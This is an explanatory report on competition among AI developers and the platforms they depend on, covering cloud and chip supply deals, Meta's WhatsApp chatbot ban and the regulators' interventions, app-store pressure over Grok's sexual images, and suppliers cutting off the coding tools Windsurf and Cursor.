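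In February 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's "stateless" API, in which each request contains everything the model needs and the server keeps nothing afterwards. OpenAI and Amazon therefore designed a "stateful" service for AI agents, which stores an agent's files, progress and approvals between requests. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that this service fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right.

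The agent would run on Amazon's cloud, but its stateless calls to OpenAI models would go to Microsoft's Azure. Amazon therefore could not serve these customers without sending some business to Microsoft. In a joint statement with OpenAI on the day of the announcement, Microsoft (2026) also said that its revenue share covered sales through other clouds. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue.

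Two months later Microsoft gave up the exclusive right altogether. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its sales until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%, so OpenAI would owe Microsoft $2 billion on $10 billion of sales through Amazon, unless its payments had already reached the cap.

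The revenue-share payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and he is clearly right about the revenue share. But part of the clause may have survived, because the April announcement does not mention Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, those rights end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.

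Suing OpenAI could have reduced the value of Microsoft's own investment. At its October stake, Microsoft would have lost about $270 million for every $1 billion that a dispute took off OpenAI's value. Its shares also let it profit from OpenAI's sales through Amazon, which exclusive hosting would have prevented. OpenAI gained the most from the April agreement, but Microsoft gave up rights that had become expensive to defend and got a revenue share that no AGI declaration could end.

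### Anthropic's several suppliers

Anthropic bought from rival providers much earlier. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic or promised to.

| Supplier | Chips | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | More than $100 billion over ten years from 2026 |
| Google | TPUs | Up to a million chips and more than a gigawatt, with a further agreement in April 2026 |
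| Microsoft | Nvidia | $30 billion of Azure services |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |

The Amazon figure comes from InterCapital and the Azure figure from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which also records the April agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. The number of TPUs comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Spread evenly over ten years, $100 billion is about $830 million a month, while Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026.

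Anthropic has several suppliers and, unlike OpenAI, has never needed one's permission to buy from another. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could give more of its next order to Google. But a second supplier helps only if it has chips to spare. During the shortage of late 2023, developers told reporters they were waiting months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. In May 2026, market analysts at IDC (2026) judged that Amazon and Google had still not fully met Anthropic's needs.

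### What it costs to change chips

A developer switching cloud providers can easily copy its model's weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. Training data takes up much more space, and some clouds charge "egress fees" for moving data out, but most of the expense of switching is in software.

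To run quickly, a model needs kernels, which are small programs that control how a chip performs operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and how it moves those numbers between memory and the arithmetic units. Nvidia's GPUs contain thousands of small processing units, which engineers program through the company's CUDA software. TPUs and Trainium chips do most of their arithmetic on large grids of multipliers, which are efficient only if the software supplies blocks of numbers in the right shape. As FTC staff explain, CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips and Amazon's Neuron software only with Amazon's, so a developer that switches has to rewrite the code that deals directly with the chip. Other tools can translate much of the remaining code automatically, but they rarely match the performance of hand-tuned kernels.

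Engineers also have to divide the model up again. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so many chips each hold a part of it and constantly exchange results. The best way to divide it depends on each chip's memory and the speed of the links between chips, which vary by manufacturer.

Then the developer has to check that the model still works as well as before. Chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The differences are tiny, but over weeks they can build up and make the training run unstable. The check is easier for a finished model, because its weights no longer change.

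A hypothetical developer spends $1.25 billion a month on chips and switches to another type at the same price, but at first its software gets only 80% as much work out of each dollar. It needs 25% more chips to do the same work, which costs about $310 million more a month. Employing 200 engineers for a year at $1 million each would cost $200 million, less than the developer would save if they closed the gap one month sooner.

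The delay in switching cloud providers may matter more than the money. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and FTC staff found a change to its public code labelled "move to azure" from December 2020, 17 months later. The change was to code for GPT-2, an old model by then, so OpenAI may have moved its important work much sooner. But a developer that changes chips as well as cloud providers has more code to rewrite.

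When FTC staff wrote their report, Amazon's and Google's chips were available only through their own clouds, so a developer that left either cloud also had to stop using its chips. Nvidia's chips are in many clouds, which makes it easier to change provider but leaves the developer dependent on Nvidia. Anthropic avoids much of the delay of switching by keeping its software working on all three companies' chips, but it has to pay for that work even when it has no plans to switch.

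### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic also rents computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models through xAI. The first agreement, in May 2026, gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic was very short of computing power, and SpaceX wanted revenue from unused chips before it listed its shares. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of delays in the links and mismatched chips. These problems matter much less to a tenant answering users' requests from one site than to a company training a model across several, so Colossus 1 may have been worth more to Anthropic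 than to SpaceX.

The original terms made it easy for SpaceX to withdraw the capacity. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). After the first three months, either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but might need the chips back if computing power became very scarce (NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026)). Anthropic would probably find them hardest to replace then.

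Musk also claimed a right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) notes that the press release did not include this condition. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls the condition a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The condition has no legal force if it is not in the contract, but SpaceX would hardly need it because it can end the contract on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. The condition would matter mainly if SpaceX wanted to cut Anthropic off immediately, or before it was allowed to give notice.

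Anthropic and SpaceX have since made their arrangement much larger and somewhat more secure. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares SpaceX's June prospectus with the registration statement Anthropic filed in October for its own share sale. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Neither company can cancel before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under another. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice.

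The total is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic has to pay. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as each agreement allowed, its last payments would fall no later than the end of June 2027. At $3.1 billion a month, it would owe at most about $22 billion from December 2026 until then. SpaceX can also take back all the chips by that date, so the agreements don't guarantee Anthropic's access beyond it.

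A withdrawal would force Anthropic to find hundreds of thousands of spare chips in three months. Anthropic would have few kernels to rewrite, because it already runs Claude on Nvidia chips elsewhere. Its position therefore depends more on how scarce chips are in mid-2027 than on how portable its software is.

### When the provider needs the developer

SpaceX would also lose a great deal. A buyer listed as "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that this was Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, or about 49% of SpaceX's total revenue if the rest stayed the same.

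SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that its business did not substantially depend on the Anthropic agreements. It argued that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else during the shortage, or use it for its own models. That was plausible at $1.25 billion a month but is harder to believe at $3.1 billion, especially if Anthropic leaves because the shortage has eased.

Microsoft faces a similar risk with OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services. It has to plan data centres years before OpenAI has fully paid for the computing they provide. If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose sales and its OpenAI shares would fall in value. But Microsoft has many other Azure customers and can use spare chips for its own products.

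In November a report suggested that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the computing power back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). SpaceX has been building quickly, and Musk expects it to add about ten gigawatts in 2027, compared with a total of 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. That would make SpaceX less likely to need the chips Anthropic rents for Grok, but it would also leave SpaceX with far more capacity to fill.

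Google also rents compute from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, and Musk says it wants more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Google would have to more than quadruple its payments to replace Anthropic's, and from 2027 it too can leave on 90 days' notice.

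## Platforms that compete with the AI developers they serve

Anthropic's payments give SpaceX a good reason to keep serving a competitor. Meta had much less reason to keep other companies' AI assistants on WhatsApp, because they competed with its own assistant, Meta AI, and paid nothing for the replies they sent. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude them, and competition authorities in Europe and Brazil moved to stop the change.

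### Meta's ban on chatbots

Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. Meta launched it in 2018, partly to make money from the app, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. In *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*, Gomes (2026), a commissioner at Brazil's competition authority, CADE, explains that businesses paid for marketing messages, messages about things like orders and payments, and login codes. Customer service replies were free for 24 hours after the user's most recent message. Meta expected businesses that used the free replies to buy the other kinds of message too.

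A chatbot does little except reply, so nearly everything it sent was free.

Meta's new terms for the WhatsApp Business API, published on 15 October 2025, banned AI providers from using the API if AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" they offered through it. Meta would decide "in its sole discretion" when this was the case. The ban applied immediately to new services and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. An airline could still use an OpenAI model to answer passengers' questions on WhatsApp, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT there.

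The ban covered ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, as well as smaller assistants such as Luzia, Zapia and Poke. Kumari reported in the newspaper Business Standard that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. OpenAI confirmed that it would leave the platform by the deadline.

All of these companies could still reach people through their own apps or websites, but this helped some more than others. ChatGPT was already famous, whereas Luzia and Zapia told CADE that most of their Brazilian users came to them through WhatsApp, which has about 148 million users in the country. Gomes adds that many Brazilian mobile plans don't count WhatsApp towards a customer's data allowance. Someone on such a plan can talk to an assistant inside WhatsApp for free but uses up data in the assistant's own app.

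Meta gave two main reasons for the ban. A spokesperson said in December 2025 that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support" (Republic World, *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots*, 2025). Meta also told CADE that chatbot users needed constant support and that it received no payment for any of this. It argued that developers did not need WhatsApp because they had other ways to reach users.

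### How the authorities intervened

Competition investigations often take years, and by the end a small company may have gone out of business. Authorities can therefore issue interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. To issue them, the European Commission must find that a company has broken competition law "at first sight" and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. CADE similarly requires signs of an infringement and a danger that waiting would cause harm that is difficult to repair.

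Gomes draws on a note that Juliette Caminade wrote for the OECD to explain when an authority should take the risk. It should act if the expected irreparable harm from doing nothing exceeds the expected irreparable harm from a mistaken order. If p is the probability that the conduct is illegal, this means

p × (harm from failing to stop illegal conduct) > (1 − p) × (harm from stopping legal conduct).

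If wrongly letting Meta exclude its competitors would do three times as much lasting harm as wrongly making it keep them, the authority should act if it thinks the ban is more than 25% likely to be illegal. In practice CADE is cautious. Gomes's office found 80 cases in which someone had asked for interim measures, and CADE had granted them in 26.

Italy acted first. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) had been investigating since July whether Meta abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp and displaying it more prominently than other assistants. In November it extended the case to the new terms, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them. Meta then added an exception to its terms for users with Italian phone numbers.

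In Brazil, Luzia and Zapia complained to CADE on 21 November. On 12 January 2026, CADE's investigating office ordered Meta to suspend the ban or be fined 250,000 reais a day. Meta said it was revising its terms to comply, but it also appealed to CADE's tribunal and asked a federal court to suspend the order in the meantime. The court suspended it, and Meta applied the ban in Brazil. On 3 March the court reversed itself, finding the order proportionate and saying that judges should defer to CADE's expertise. The tribunal unanimously upheld the order the next day, according to CADE. Gomes wrote that Meta had to stop applying the terms and also let the excluded chatbots resume their work as before.

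The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. On 9 February, its *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) set out the preliminary view that Meta had broken EU competition law. On 4 March, the day of the Brazilian ruling, Meta announced that it would let chatbots back into WhatsApp for a fee.

### Paid access

Meta had already begun charging in Italy on 16 February, reportedly about five euro cents per message. In Brazil it charged $0.0625, the same as for a marketing message, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction*. Meta argued that the Brazilian order prohibited only exclusion and that its fee was reasonable and in line with other platforms' fees.

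A marketing rate is expensive for a chatbot, which may send dozens of messages in an afternoon, whereas a shop may make a sale with one. At the Brazilian rate, a person who gets 20 replies a day would cost the chatbot's owner $1.25 a day, or $37.50 in a 30-day month. If 50 million people each got one ChatGPT reply a day, OpenAI would owe Meta about $1.1 billion a year. Splitting an answer into three messages triples the charge.

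Both authorities treated the fee as another form of the ban. In April CADE ruled that Meta had breached the interim order and should pay the daily fine until it complied. Gomes linked the case to "constructive refusal to deal", in which a dominant company offers access on terms so costly that they have much the same effect as a refusal. The Commission reached a similar preliminary view that month and held a hearing on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

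On 13 May, eight days after the hearing, Meta stopped charging in Italy and the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). The European Commission still issued its order on 9 June. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover if it did not comply.

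Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, still described the fee as blocking access, although Meta says the fee had ended nearly four weeks earlier. In practice, the order therefore mainly stopped Meta from bringing the fee back. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy at the Commission, said the Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019 and would do so again in similar circumstances.

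Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European companies that pay (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint was only partly fair at the time, because other businesses paid for marketing messages and login codes but could also send customer-service replies for free.

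The complaint has become stronger since then. On 1 October 2026 Meta resumed charging all businesses for service messages, except AI providers in the EEA. A European airline now pays to answer a passenger on WhatsApp, which OpenAI can do for free. Charging chatbots the ordinary rate would be an obvious compromise, but the Commission would presumably have to amend the order first, because it protects the older terms.

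| Market | Authority that intervened | When Meta charged chatbots | Position in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Italian Competition Authority, then the Commission | 16 February to 12 May 2026 | Open and free |
| Rest of the EEA | European Commission | 11 March to 12 May 2026 | Open and free |
| Brazil | CADE | From 11 March 2026 | Open, with a charge |
| Türkiye | Turkish Competition Board | Never | Open and free from 15 October |
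| Other countries | None that Meta recognises as requiring access | Not applicable | Closed to general-purpose assistants |

Meta allows general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it. They therefore remain barred from the platform in most of the world, including India, which has more WhatsApp users than any other country.

Brazil is the odd case, because Meta's policy still listed a charge there almost six months after CADE ruled against it. If the daily fine had run from 23 April, when CADE announced its ruling, to 15 October, it would have reached about 44 million reais. At five reais to the dollar, the fine is $50,000 a day, which Meta would earn from the fee on 800,000 messages. A company of Meta's size could treat that as a cost of doing business. The Commission's threatened fine of 10% of turnover is much harder to ignore, which may be why Meta gave up its fee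 in Europe before the Commission had issued the order.

### Protecting the system or excluding a rival

A platform owner can have good reasons to restrict an AI service. The service may overload the platform's servers, mislead users or use, without paying, something that others pay for. The same restriction may also help the platform's own product, so the benefit to Meta AI does not by itself prove that the stated reasons were false.

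The wording of a rule is often the best evidence of its purpose. A company worried about overload would normally limit the load, for instance by capping messages or charging heavy users more. Meta's terms instead distinguished services by what they sold, so a large retailer's AI help desk could send millions of messages while a tiny general-purpose assistant could send none. CADE's investigators similarly said that a dominant company should use the means that restrict competition least.

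Records of the harm also matter. Meta told CADE about three interruptions to WhatsApp that it blamed on AI providers, but Gomes found that it had submitted no technical explanation connecting the interruptions to chatbots. Meta knows more about its servers than anyone else, so it should have been able to produce one. Gomes also thought it illogical for Meta to let chatbots stay for three months if they were endangering the system. That inference is weaker, because a platform can have a real problem and still give its customers time to move, and shorter notice would have hurt them more.

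Chatbots stayed on WhatsApp in Italy after the December order, which made the Italian exception a rough experiment. Gomes had seen no reports of damage by March, but Italy is only one country, and outsiders might not hear about strain that Meta's engineers contained.

Meta's earlier behaviour also counts against it. Meta said it had never designed the API for chatbots, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly promoted the idea of outside AI services in Meta's apps. The Turkish authority found that Meta had given some AI providers technical support. Luzia and Zapia accused Meta of "embrace, extend, extinguish", a phrase from the American antitrust case against Microsoft. They say Meta invited AI companies in, launched a competing assistant, and then expelled them. The same sequence could also mean that Meta encouraged an experiment and later regretted the cost.

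Meta's strongest reason for excluding competitors was that they did not pay, since it had a legitimate interest in not serving them for free. If Meta had let them back at a price close to the cost of carrying their messages, that would have supported its account. It chose the marketing rate instead, and the Commission concluded that competitors could not operate at that price. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full decision also rejects Meta's arguments that competitors strained its systems and had little need for WhatsApp.

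The evidence so far favours exclusion over protection, at least as the reason for banning assistants outright. But neither CADE nor the Commission has yet reached a final decision, and Gomes wrote that CADE could revise its order if it turned out that people mostly used Luzia and Zapia through the assistants' own apps.

### Assistants on Android phones

Google faces a similar complaint about its Android phone software, where its argument about protecting users is stronger. The Commission found that assistants competing with Google's Gemini could not use important phone functions, such as starting when the user says a phrase or taking actions in other apps. Under the Digital Markets Act, it specified in July 2026 which features Google must open to them for free. It also required Google to share certain search data with other companies, including AI services that search the web.

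Google has asked an EU court to cancel both decisions and to suspend them in the meantime. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) expects the case to raise the question of when users' privacy should limit competitors' access.

A chatbot on WhatsApp receives only what people send it. An assistant that can act in other apps might read private messages or spend money, so a phone maker has good reason to check which assistants get that permission. Google's case for restricting access would be stronger if it published security requirements that Gemini also had to meet. If an outside assistant met those requirements and was still refused permission, security would be a poor explanation.

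### App stores and Grok's sexual images

In January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexual images of real women, and in some cases of children, and posting them on X. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to Apple and Google on 9 January asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the problem was fixed. Apple and Google kept the apps, although their store rules prohibit this kind of content.

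That same day, X restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but let anyone who paid continue using the tools. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also said it would block the creation of such images where they were illegal.

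Governments had acted in the days between the two announcements. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it a day later, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after receiving assurances from the company.

The public timeline does not clearly show whose pressure worked. The second set of changes came after the national blocks, which suggests that governments had an effect, but xAI also knew that the app stores could remove its apps under rules it had already accepted. A store can threaten removal privately without ever having to carry it out.

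Apple can stop new downloads of an app on iPhones in every country without a court order or a new law. If Apple removed Grok, the chatbot would still be available on the web, and people who had already installed the app could generally keep it. A government can block the website too, but only within its borders. It can also investigate what a company knew and impose fines for past harm, as Ofcom and the Commission may do in their cases against X.

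This was also an unusually clear case of a condition that protects people. The victims had not agreed to anything and could not protect themselves by choosing another app. The harm was visible, and xAI could comply by fixing one feature and still compete with every other chatbot. Luzia had no such option under Meta's ban, because it could comply only if it stopped being a general-purpose assistant.

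### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

Apple would have had to be careful about removing Grok, because xAI and X had already filed an antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas in August 2025. The plaintiffs argued that the agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software gave OpenAI a flow of users and requests that no other chatbot could get. They also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store and holding back competing apps.

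Apple said it ran the store fairly, and OpenAI called the suit part of a pattern of harassment by Musk. In autumn 2025 Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case, letting xAI try to prove its claims without deciding whether they were true.

The claim about App Store rankings looks the weaker of the two. Claude reached the top of the store's charts during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which would be surprising if Apple were systematically holding back ChatGPT's competitors. But the charts largely reflect downloads, while Apple's staff choose the apps the store recommends, so Apple's internal records of how they choose would be much better evidence.

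xAI's claim about the iPhone agreement depends on how much ChatGPT's place on the iPhone was worth. Apple could reasonably start with one partner while it worked out how to handle users' requests safely. That reason would be less persuasive if the contract prevented Apple from adding a second partner that met the same standards. xAI also has to show that it lost a substantial number of users, even though iPhone owners could always install Grok themselves.

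### When a model supplier cuts off a customer

Companies that make AI models can also be the stronger party. Windsurf and Cursor sell programming tools that let software developers use models from several suppliers, and those suppliers sell their own programming tools. Windsurf and Cursor each lost a supplier's goodwill when a competitor of that supplier tried to buy them.

In spring 2025 news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Customers could still use Claude in Windsurf if they bought access from Anthropic themselves. Windsurf had its own programming models, but many customers had chosen it because they wanted Claude.

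Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company. Claude soon returned to Windsurf although computing power was still scarce, which suggests that ownership mattered more than the shortage.

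Anthropic was therefore keeping its models from a competitor, and said so fairly openly. The important difference from Meta's conduct is that Windsurf could offer its customers good models from OpenAI and Google the next day. Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers unless it has a dominant position. Anthropic also had a legitimate worry about what OpenAI might learn from the many Claude answers that passed through Windsurf. The short notice is harder to defend, since the reports of a purchase were weeks old and Windsurf's customers had done nothing wrong.

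OpenAI gave much more notice when it was in Anthropic's position. SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed a cut-off of 12 November, 76 days later.

Cursor also had a better fallback than Windsurf. It had offered its own programming model, Composer, since October 2025, and its new owner had the Grok models and many chips, so Cursor could keep running without OpenAI. These would not fully replace OpenAI's models, because part of Cursor's appeal was that customers could switch between the leading models in one place. Customers who preferred OpenAI's models could move to OpenAI's own programming tool.

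How much the loss hurts Cursor depends largely on whether Anthropic keeps supplying it. Anthropic has the same competitive reason as OpenAI to stop, and its treatment of Windsurf shows that it is willing to. But Anthropic depends on SpaceX for much of its computing power.
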